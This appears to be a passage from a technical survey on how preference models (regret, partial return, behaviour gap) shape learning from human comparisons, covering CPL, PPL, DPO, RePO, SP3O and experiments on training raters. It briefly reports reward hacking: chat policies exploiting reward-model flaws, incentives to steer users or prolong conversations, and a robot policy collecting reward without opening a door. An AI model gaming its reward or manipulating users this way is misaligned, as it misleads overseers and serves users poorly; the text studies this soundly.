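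This is what the regret reading predicts, but it is weak support. Both runs ended up exploiting errors in the reward model, which could easily hide any benefit from planning ahead. Some of the flaws were even the same, such as asking several questions at once. (That flaw also suggests that single-reply preferences don't always undervalue questions.)

Adding up these scores causes another problem in chat. Raters compare replies to the same message, so a reward model predicts the same answers if it adds 3 to every reply to one message and subtracts 2 from every reply to another. In the grids, comparisons between segments from different places linked the states, so only one constant was left undetermined. In chat, every possible conversation so far has its own undetermined constant. A policy trained to maximize the sum could learn to steer users toward messages with high constants, or to keep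 them talking. Averaging the scores, as Baldo and colleagues did, removes the incentive to prolong a conversation, because a constant raises the average equally at any length, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer.

Raters could instead compare whole conversations. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to fit an advantage for each turn, then trains the model on one turn at a time. In the paper's main task, a model has up to ten rounds to find out what a simulated programmer wants and write the code, and it succeeds if the code passes hidden tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks before training, 34.4% after training directly on pairs of conversations, and 40.4% after turn-by-turn training, which equaled GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from giving the advantage function the correct code during training. Without it, the success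 rate was 31.2%.

The true reward in this task is 0 until the final answer. If the fitted function had matched it, every early question would have scored 0, and training on early turns would have had no signal to learn from. The function must therefore have captured something about where a question leads, though the comparisons didn't require this. Zhou and colleagues show that for complete conversations on the same task, adding up rewards and adding up advantages predict the same choices, provided chance plays no part in what follows a reply. The terms cancel in the same way as when the two preference models agree on complete runs from a common start, and this holds for the advantages of any policy, not just the best one. Comparisons of whole conversations therefore can't show which reading is right either. The structure of the network and the extra information probably determined which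 of the many functions that fit the comparisons the network learned.

Excerpts of several turns that stop before the end would be more revealing. In their slides, Knox and colleagues point out that the standard reading fails on them if the discount factor stays at 0. It then ignores every reward after the first, so two excerpts that open with the same reply get the same score, even if one goes on to help the user and the other to insult them. A higher factor fixes the formula, but training on single replies then no longer matches it. The regret reading needs no such change because it adds up the advantages of all the replies in the excerpt and still picks the best reply at each turn. The two readings would also predict different human choices. An excerpt that stops after two useful questions has collected little reward and has no regret, while one with a quick, presumptuous answer may have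 more of both. None of these multi-turn experiments asked people to choose between such excerpts.

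## Robot arms and language models trained on regret without a reward model

Regret took a lot of computation on the delivery map because every new guess at the reward changed the state values. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) by dropping the reward function. CPL adjusts a policy until the policy's probabilities explain the raters' answers. This made regret usable for robot arms with continuous movements and camera images, whereas the earlier work used small grids.

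### An advantage written as a probability

The policy with the highest expected reward can take the same action every time it reaches a given state. CPL uses a variant of reinforcement learning that adds an *entropy bonus* for varied behaviour. At each step, the policy receives

r(s, a) − α log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Rare actions earn a larger bonus because the logarithm of a small probability is strongly negative. The best policy under this rule, written π*, takes every action at least occasionally and takes better actions more often. Brian Ziebart showed in 2010 how its probabilities relate to the optimal advantage A:

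A(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Suppose a robot makes one choice between a good action worth 0 and a poor one worth −2, and α is 1. Without the bonus, the advantages are 0 and −2. With it, the best policy chooses the two actions in proportion to exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so it takes the good action with probability 0.88 and the poor one with probability 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.13 and −2.13, are the new advantages. They still differ by 2, but both are 0.13 lower than before because the best mixture of the two actions, with its bonus, is worth 0.13. With a smaller α, the policy takes the good action more often, reaching 98% of the time when α is 0.5.

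### Training the policy on comparisons

The regret model predicts a rater's choice from the sum of the advantages in each segment. Hejna and colleagues replace every advantage with α log π(a|s), which gives each segment the score

S = α × (log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + …).

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B)))), and the loss is cross-entropy. Discounting reduces the later terms, as before. The formula uses only the probabilities of the policy being trained, with no reward or state value.

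In the example with two actions, an untrained policy takes each half the time, so the scores are equal and every answer adds 0.69 to the loss. If 88 of 100 raters choose the good action, the average loss is lowest, at 0.37, when the policy takes that action 88% of the time. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability of taking it approaches 1.

The same arithmetic applies to longer segments. If a policy steps toward the goal 90% of the time in every cell of the corridor, Walker A's two good steps score 2 × log 0.9 = −0.21 and Walker B's two bad ones score 2 × log 0.1 = −4.61. The formula gives a probability of 0.99 that a rater prefers A. Training on a rater's choice of A over B therefore makes the policy more likely to step toward the goal in every cell the two walkers passed through.

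The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so if one action's score rises, another's must fall. This rules out the unknown constant that could send a walker on endless laps. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always the best policy for some reward function. With unlimited answers from raters who follow the regret formula, including its logistic noise, it is the best policy for the true reward. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to learn in practice.

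With limited data, a policy can favour actions that no rater has seen. Suppose the robot has a third action that never appears in a comparison, and raters split evenly between the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits the answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which would mostly take the unseen action. Hejna and colleagues address this by giving the rejected segment less weight. If its score counts half, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

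Researchers tested contrastive preference learning (CPL) on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. The segments being compared came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline fitted a reward with the partial return formula and then trained a policy on it. With few comparisons per segment, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when both methods received the objects' positions as numbers, and the two performed about equally on most tasks when they received images. Training on images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with the baseline. CPL's networks had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for the baseline.

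The competitor was not at an obvious disadvantage, even though a program had generated the preference labels from regret, because exact advantages work well as rewards. Hejna and colleagues prove that this remains true with the entropy bonus. CPL's lead is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of skipping a training stage than for the harm of choosing the wrong preference model.

### When a poor policy made the segment

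Optimal advantage measures an action on the assumption that the best policy takes over afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that this ignores the *behaviour policy*, the one that actually produced the segment. They reserve the word "regret" for a quantity that includes it. The name *behaviour gap* will keep that quantity apart from the regret of a segment:

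behaviour gap of a step = V(s) − Q_b(s, a),

where Q_b(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a and the behaviour policy b then carries on.

The difference can be large. A walker who moves at random through the four-cell corridor steps from cell 3 to cell 2, toward the goal. The step has no regret, but from cell 2 this walker will need 14 more steps on average. The expected total is −15, so the behaviour gap is −3 − (−15) = 12. A second walker, who almost always goes straight to the goal, mistakenly steps from cell 3 to cell 4. The expected total is about −5 and the gap is about 2, so this mistake scores better on behaviour gap than the random walker's correct step.

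Cho and colleagues want to include the behaviour policy because of a problem they call *likelihood mismatch*. Suppose a robot can go through either of two doors. A skilled robot collects a reward of 20 behind door 1. A clumsy one fumbles there but collects 10 behind door 2. Comparisons of each robot's own runs favour door 1 for the skilled robot and door 2 for the clumsy one. A learning algorithm that assumes the best policy produced every run attributes this conflict to chance in the environment rather than to clumsiness, and may conclude that door 2 is the better choice.

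Whether this mismatch occurs depends on how raters judge the robot's choices. If they judged exactly by optimal advantage, they would approve of entering door 1 whichever robot did it, and would count the fumbling as a separate mistake. The mismatch arises when they judge a choice by what that particular robot did afterwards. This is plausible for long segments, but in a segment of one or two steps, a rater could hardly tell which robot they were watching.

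### The added divergence term

The behaviour gap is the regret of the action plus the value lost to the behaviour policy's later mistakes. Cho and colleagues prove that, with the entropy bonus, this lost value equals α times a sum of *Kullback-Leibler divergences*, one for each future state, discounted for delay. The divergence measures how differently two policies choose. It averages log(b/π*) over the actions of the behaviour policy and is zero when the two policies agree. If a robot picks the good and poor actions above with equal probability, while the best policy picks them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.43.

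An exact calculation would require running the behaviour policy onward from every step of every segment. Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) uses the next L steps of the segment itself as a sample. The score of the step at time t is α times

log π(a_t|s_t) + average over the next L steps of [log π(a|s) − log b(a|s)].

With L = 0, this is CPL. In the simplified formula, the behaviour policy's probabilities are fixed numbers, so they don't push the learned policy toward any action. They only change how unexpected each answer is, and so how strongly training responds to it.

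When nobody recorded the behaviour policy, Cho and colleagues assume it always takes the action seen in the segment, which makes log b zero. The formula is then the same as CPL, except that it counts most steps twice and the earliest ones less. This version did almost as well as the full method when all segments came from policies of similar skill, but clearly worse when the skill varied, so recording the behaviour policy seems to help with mixed data.

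The table shows success rates in percent on a dataset with few comparisons per segment. The dataset mixed segments from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. Imitation means copying the segments that raters preferred.

| Task | Imitation | Reward-based method | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 12.2 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 83.8 |
| Button pressing | 63.7 | 71.0 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Door opening | 17.8 | 44.1 | 18.5 | 34.3 |
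| Drawer opening | 38.7 | 47.5 | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Plate sliding | 70.7 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 60.7 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

PPL beat CPL on every task here, and in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset that Cho and colleagues tried. It beat the reward-based method in 14 combinations and lost in 10, including all four for door opening. PPL's networks had about 6% as many parameters as the reward-based method's, which may matter more to some developers than a few points in success rate.

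CPL is a weak baseline in this table, since it did worse than plain imitation on four of the six tasks. It did much better when Cho and colleagues ran both methods on the original data from Hejna and colleagues. Average success over the six tasks was then 64% for CPL and 65% for PPL with many comparisons, and 62% and 63% with few. Cho and colleagues' own datasets differ from the original data in more than the mixture of policies. Hejna and colleagues had cut the recordings once the robot succeeded, while Cho and colleagues left them whole and labeled them with a less refined program. PPL's large gains on the newer datasets may therefore come from robustness to noisy or repetitive data as well as from correcting likelihood mismatch.

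PPL failed differently on the door-opening task, where it achieved the highest return of any method but a low success rate. Cho and colleagues suspect that a policy can collect the benchmark's handwritten reward without properly opening the door. If so, reading comparisons as regret wouldn't fix the problem, because the labels measured regret relative to that same reward, and a policy could follow them well and still leave the door shut.

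### The same idea in language models

Many developers already train language models on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and others in 2023, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their approach in which the compared segments are one step long and start from the same state. The value of that state then cancels, so reward and regret predict the same choice.

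DPO replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the original model, so its score for a reply is α log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the reply's probabilities under the trained and original models. Suppose training raises one reply's probability from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 4% to 2%. The two replies are now equally likely, but their ratios π/π₀ are 2 and ½. With α = 1, DPO predicts an 80% chance that raters prefer the first reply, or odds of 4 to 1.

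In 2026, Kim and colleagues applied regret to written reasoning with Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), which treats a solution as a sequence of steps. RePO scores each step by adding the divergence term to DPO's score. This term is an average over the later steps that compares the probabilities of the model in training with those of the model that wrote the text. They argue that DPO implicitly treats every text as if the model in training had written it, which is wrong when the texts come from several other models. Taehyun Cho is a joint first author of both this work and the robot study.

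Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the most interesting competitor. It learns from labels that mark single replies as good or bad, and its formula borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than gains. The formula includes neither regret nor a behaviour policy.

The table compares the methods on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult chat requests, scored by win rate. The other three tests are sets of math problems, scored by the percentage of correct answers.

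| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| MinervaMath | 1.7 billion | 16.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 |
| MinervaMath | 4 billion | 27.2 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

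RePO usually beats DPO, often by a wide margin. It also has a higher raw win rate than KTO on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 at both model sizes. But KTO beats RePO on Arena-Hard at both sizes, and on all five mathematics tests with the larger model. KTO doesn't use regret, yet it achieves most of the same improvement over DPO, so it is hard to credit the improvement to regret.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters using the version of the method that doesn't need the behaviour policy. The base model trained this way scored 62.2% on GSM8K, close to KTO's 61.6% and far above DPO's 44.5%. On the instruction-tuned model, the method gave the best MATH score, 46.5%, but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.0% to 80.4%, while KTO raised it to 84.6%.

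Another experiment gives more direct evidence of how RePO works. Kim and colleagues cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) of correct solutions and added up to 30,000 training pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the cut one. With the smaller Qwen model, this raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7% and left RePO's at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already penalizes unfinished solutions, so these pairs add nothing to its training. The results fit that explanation, but RePO also had less room to improve because it started with a higher score.

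The experiment also shows how much the comparison depends on the DPO run. With the larger model, DPO scores 63.7% on MATH here but 56.7% in the main results. RePO scores 65.5% in both, so its lead is 1.8 points here and 8.9 points in the main results.

### Between partial return and regret

Assmus and colleagues also train without a reward model, but they assume raters imagine the current policy continuing after the segment ends. The preference models differ mainly in their assumptions about the time before and after a segment.

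| Preference model | Value of the starting point | After the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Ignored | Ignored |
| SP3O | Ignored | The same policy carries on |
| Behaviour gap (PPL) | Subtracted at every step | The same policy carries on, counted at every step |
| Regret (CPL) | Subtracted | The best policy takes over |

Their algorithm, SP3O, repeats a short cycle.

1. The current policy acts, and the algorithm cuts its behaviour into segments and pairs them.
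2. Raters answer each pair many times. If 88% prefer the first segment, the logistic formula run backwards gives a difference in score of 2.
3. The algorithm makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to that difference and within a limit, and starts again.

Assmus and colleagues prove that improving the policy on segments in this way moves it in the same direction as improving it on whole runs. SP3O leaves out the value of the starting point, which makes it an incomplete description of people but does little harm to the algorithm. That value is the same whatever the agent does next, so on average it doesn't favour any action. If raters did take it into account, the training signal would still point in the right direction.

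When segments are short, raters' answers depend heavily on their guesses about the future. Longer segments reduce that dependence, but raters can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time. In an experiment with a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the total viewing time allowed. On three simulated robots, SP3O beat the other methods tested on the longest runs, but only with the best of three segment lengths in each case.

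SP3O needs a very large number of answers. For runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, the standard budget is 2,250 pairs per update. With 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, that makes about 11 million answers. A program can supply that many, but paying raters for them would be too expensive. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only cases where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest using AI feedback or a fitted model of the raters, which would bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

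### Who answered the comparisons

These methods rest on claims about human judgement, but very few of their training data came from people.

| Method | Task | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| CPL | Robot arm | A program that estimated regret from the benchmark's reward |
| CPL | Walking and hopping robots | 100 or 500 human answers per dataset, extended by a fitted model |
| PPL | Robot arm | A program that estimated regret from the benchmark's reward |
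| RePO | Chat | Synthetic pairs made by the method of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements |
| RePO | Mathematics | Whether the final answer was correct |
| SP3O | Simulated robots | A program that used the benchmark's reward |
| SP3O | Less toxic text | An automatic toxicity score |

For the robot arm, the labelling programs first trained an expert policy to a 100% success rate, then used its value estimates to decide which of two segments had less regret. When CPL learns well from these labels, it shows that the algorithm can use judgements of regret, but not that people make them. For PPL, the labels don't even seem to fit the method's own assumption. The expert's estimates describe what the expert would achieve after each action, which is close to the optimal advantage, whereas the behaviour gap depends on what the original policy would achieve. If so, PPL's gains can't come from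 describing the labeller more accurately.

RePO's mathematics data pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. Reward and regret rank each pair in the same order, so these data can't be used to tell which better describes human judgement. In the chat experiments, language models also judged the results, so no people took part in training or testing. SP3O's text experiment is even further from its theory. The algorithm compared sentences by their own toxicity without estimating how the text would continue, which amounts to using partial return.

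The only test of CPL on human answers reused data from the Preference Transformer study, whose researchers had themselves compared the movements of simulated robots. Hejna and colleagues first fitted a model to predict which of two whole segments the rater would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The table shows the resulting policies' scores on the benchmark's scale. "Mixed" recordings include expert behaviour, and "replay" recordings come from an agent still in training.

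| Robot and recordings | Human answers | Reward-based method | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, mixed | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL beat the ordinary reward-based method on three of the four datasets and beat Preference Transformer on one. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL failed on the walker's replay data because a single person labelled them using rules planned in advance, so the answers may not follow regret. That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how much CPL's results depend on the raters. The delivery study is much better evidence about human judgement because it checked which formula predicted people's answers before training anything on them.

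### When the exit moves

A developer who trains a policy directly has no separate record of what the raters wanted, which matters when the environment changes. Suppose a builder replaces the wall at the far end of the corridor with a second exit, so that a walker in cell 4 can leave in one step. The true reward is still −1 per step, and a planner given that reward will send the walker through the new exit. A policy trained by CPL in the old corridor still walks to the old goal, which takes four steps from cell 4, so its policy regret there is 3.

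Nor can the developer simply recover the reward from the policy. Cho and colleagues show that every reward function with the same best policy has the form

r(s, a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γ × (expected β of the next state),

where γ is the discount factor and β can be any function of the state. The simplest choice sets β to zero and uses the advantages themselves as rewards. In the corridor without the entropy bonus, that gives 0 for a step toward the old goal and −1 for walking into the former wall. The walker then still prefers the old goal, because the long way there costs nothing. To get back the true −1 per step, the developer would have to set β to the state values, which comparisons of regret don't reveal.

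An explicit reward fitted to judgements of regret has the same ambiguity unless something restricts its form. The delivery study restricted it to reward weights for six features, which the team could apply to new maps. A policy trained for one map doesn't provide reward weights that can be reused on another.

A reward model can also score new behaviour without asking anyone. If there is no reward model, improving the policy further requires new comparisons, collected either throughout training, as in SP3O, or in new rounds. Cho and colleagues say that training on a fixed set of comparisons can't take a policy far beyond the behaviour in that set, and they recommend collecting comparisons of the policy's behaviour as it improves.

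Adding a second goal also takes more work. With an explicit reward, a developer can subtract a penalty for collisions and train again. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) instead uses an extra label that marks each segment as safe or unsafe. The method minimises CPL's loss subject to a constraint that makes safe segments likely and unsafe ones unlikely under the policy. The paper reports safe policies with high rewards on both synthetic and human feedback. But each safety label applies to a whole segment, so if the developer later decides that a different kind of contact is dangerous, someone has to label the segments again.

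## Teaching raters to answer as the algorithm assumes

Researchers wrote the programs that labelled the robot data to compare behaviour by regret. People choose their own criteria, and the remedies so far have adapted the preference model to how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the preference model fixed and tried to change how people answer.

Training raters to follow a model could be useful even if researchers learned to describe human judgement perfectly, because a perfect description might be too complicated for an algorithm to learn from. Partial return takes little computation, and there is a proof that enough answers based on regret determine the best policies. A developer might prefer to choose a model for such advantages and train raters to answer as it assumes.

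In each of five experiments with the delivery game or a variant of it, the team steered some groups toward a particular preference model and left a control group alone. The percentages below show how often people made the same choice as someone strictly following the target model. The last column shows whether the steered group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

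| What the researchers changed | Target model | Control group | Steered group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
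| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

### Numbers on the screen

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return, labelled "score", while they compared routes. Another 43 saw each route's regret, labelled "opportunity cost". The 42 people in the control group saw only the routes. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

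Both steered groups' answers moved a long way toward the number they were shown, and the learned rewards improved at nearly every dataset size. As the researchers say, this is only a proof of concept, because the numbers are calculated from the true reward, and a developer who already had the true reward would not need to learn one.

The size of the shift is also uncertain, because the groups judged different pairs. One route ended the trip early in 21% of the control group's pairs, but in 46% of the partial return group's and 41% of the regret group's. Reaching the destination is easy to prefer, so easier pairs may explain part of the higher agreement. The researchers also lost the data from everyone they had excluded for misunderstanding the game, so they can't tell how many people were excluded from each group.

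### Half an hour of training

The second experiment used a method that developers could copy. The researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return, which they called the "score so far". They trained another ten to judge by the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. For two routes from the same starting point, the biggest possible final score gives the same ranking as regret.

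1. Participants drove the van while watching their measure change, and worked it out themselves for a few routes.
2. They compared six pairs of routes without guidance.
3. The researchers told them to choose by the measure, went through an example, and gave feedback on six more pairs.
4. The researchers warned them against the rival way of judging. People learning partial return, for instance, were not to pick a van just because it looked likely to earn more later. Six more pairs with feedback followed.
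5. Each person compared 50 pairs on a different map, without feedback.

Judging by the fees, which the team set at $15 an hour, a session with training took about half an hour, twice as long as one without. The extra 15 minutes or so is little time for a rater who goes on to make thousands of comparisons.

Training moved the answers toward both models, but the researchers also changed the final question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked the trained groups which path scored higher on the measure they had learned. The trained raters were therefore reporting a measurement more than a preference, and the result combines the effects of the training and the changed question.

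Training raters improved the learned reward only for the regret model. The partial return model did worse with answers from people trained in partial return than with answers from the control group, probably because the pairs lacked information that trained raters couldn't supply. Most of the 500 pairs showed random moves, and only 72 included a route that ended early, which the partial return model needs to learn whether moving costs or earns money. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the destination early, the partial return model produced good drivers more often, while the regret model's results stayed about the same.

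Oddly, the algorithm that assumed partial return learned good rewards from people trained in *regret*. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it had learned the optimal advantage, which can work well as a reward. If so, a developer using the standard algorithm on these pairs would have done better to teach raters the "wrong" model. (The paper's conclusion credits all the training with better rewards, which contradicts its own results for partial return.)

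Regret training may have helped partly by giving people a better grasp of the game. The researchers reply that if a group had only that advantage, its preferences would fit both preference models best, and no group's did. But the regret-trained group's preferences apparently also fit the partial return model better than the control group's did. Only 1 of the 11 regret-trained recruits failed the checks on understanding and attention, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups. The training may have helped people understand the game, but because the exclusions were so uneven, the remaining groups may also have differed in more than their training.

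### A new game

Real raters can't practise on the true reward of the task they will judge. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore trained people in the delivery game and then had them judge a spaceship game with different rewards. Each step had a reward of −5, or −15 in an asteroid field, and the worst ending had a reward of −100.

The partial return training carried over well to a second game, with 86% of answers matching the model. The regret training made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to mental fatigue, since these participants had to learn a harder measure and then a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), they rated staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the partial return group. They also rated their skill at working out the measure lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. The groups that stayed in one game showed no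 significant differences of this kind.

A score of 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so these people were not very tired. Their lower confidence in their skill is a more convincing explanation, because finding the best route in an unfamiliar game is hard even for someone who is alert. The researchers suggest training people's quick intuition about good decisions instead of teaching them to calculate.

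They also point out that regret training had less room for improvement because the control group already followed regret fairly closely. All three groups that received numbers or training for regret ended between 73% and 76%.

The learned reward improved after regret training even though the answers matched the regret model no better. With ten people per group, this could easily be chance, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the last column of the table.

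### Changing only the question

The easiest intervention is to reword the question. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret. The researchers chose these wordings by voting among themselves, so a wording tested on raters might do better.

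The researchers repeated the experiment in the version of the game with tunnels, where a good decision can have a bad result. To steer people toward the change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Agreement with that model rose by less than two points. The question about decision-making was meant to steer people toward regret, but the share of answers matching that model fell by almost five points. Neither change was statistically significant. The only significant shift was an unintended one toward regret, measured by cross-entropy loss, in answers to the question about which path to start with.

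The learned rewards improved for the change in expected return. For regret, they improved with larger datasets but stayed the same or got worse with smaller ones. So a developer can't count on a sensible-sounding question to make raters ignore luck.

### How people judge when nobody steers them

The control groups may provide this work's most useful evidence for regret. In the games without chance, regret matched the groups' answers better than partial return did, by 7 points in the first experiment and 13 to 15 points in the others. In those later experiments, the only measure the control groups watched while learning the delivery game was the score so far, which should have favoured partial return if it influenced them at all.

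The answers show that people look ahead to where a route leads. But because both routes in each of those later pairs began in the same place, the answers don't show whether people give too little weight to where a route began, as people did in the original delivery study.

Trained participants also found regret more reasonable. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. After the spaceship game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. However, the aim of both games was to get the highest score, so the regret rule, which refers to the "biggest possible final score", nearly restates the aim.

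The tunnels provide some evidence on whether people judge decisions or results, which the original study could not address. In that control group, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of answers and regret matched 65.9%. A two-point gap among ten people is too small to show which fits better. There is fairly good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but little that they disregard luck, as the regret model requires.

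### Does this manufacture preferences?

Showing raters a number on the screen can change many of their answers, which raises the question of whose preferences the algorithm is learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to answer. For example, someone who judges a lottery winner's result and then the decision to buy the ticket will give two different answers without having changed their mind about money.

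The experiments offer limited support for this reply, because the researchers gave participants their reward function, including a price for brick roads that stayed the same whatever question followed. The improvement in the learned rewards showed that participants were still applying the prices they had been taught. The researchers didn't measure what participants themselves wanted, before or after. A rater who brings their own wishes to a task and hears that future gains shouldn't count might conclude that the developer doesn't care about the future, and begin to judge accordingly.

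A better test would use a task in which people have their own goals. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, train one to judge by regret and the other by partial return, then learn a reward from each group with the matching preference model. If training changes only how people express their goals, the two rewards should lead to the same behaviour, provided the comparisons contain enough information for both models.

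Changing how raters express their preferences can also do harm if the developer misuses their answers. With the ambiguous flight request, for instance, a developer who asked raters about immediate outcomes and then trained on single replies would get a chatbot that guesses the city, even though asking the user serves them better.

### Ratings as survey answers

The reply also assumes that people have a settled preference before anyone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In such cases, people have no existing preference for an interface to leave unchanged.

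The examples come from two datasets in which people scored chatbot replies or the harmfulness of prompts. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version of the same request 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in about a sixth of cases.

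Scores on a 100-point scale probably drift more than choices between two options. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and preferences are even more likely to be stable when people compare delivery routes with known prices. Preferences are least stable on value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is politically neutral, and the delivery experiments offer little guidance on those.

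Yet the same research supports training raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal that they define the word differently. When raters disagree for this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question rather than treating the answers as a conflict of values. One way to do that is to teach raters the same definition.

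Developers already steer raters. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, in which developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements. (Serena Booth also worked on the delivery experiments.) The paper finds that current practice falls short of survey standards, including those on whether questions measure what they should and which population the raters represent. Slides for a short course at the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describe common training as written instructions without feedback or questions, followed immediately by real work. Participants in the delivery experiments received worked examples and practice pairs, so they were unusually well prepared by comparison.

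Researchers also influence the results when they choose whose answers to keep. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the less consistent raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 people from their question experiment, and this exclusion may have affected the results as much as the wording did.

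Whether such steering is legitimate depends on the role raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotation as extension, as evidence and as authority. If raters only extend the developer's own judgement, teaching them a rule is ordinary staff training. If their answers are evidence about what is good, training is welcome as long as it makes that evidence more accurate. But if raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, a developer who coaches them is interfering with their decision.

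### Raters who know they are training an AI

People may also change their answers without coaching because they know what the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Of the 213 participants in the first experiment, 110 learned that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other participants did, but the two groups responded similarly to fair offers. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only others would face the AI.

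Rejecting a $2 offer cost participants less than half a cent on average, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24. But an algorithm that took the rejections at face value would infer that these people preferred nothing to $2. They may have been giving up the $2 to influence how the AI would treat people later, a motive that a preference model cannot represent if it counts only the money in the current round.

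People can also keep answering in a new way after the reason for doing so is gone. In five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though they knew their answers would no longer train anything. This counts against the assumption that a new way of answering leaves a person unchanged, though a habit in a bargaining game is not necessarily a change in what someone values.

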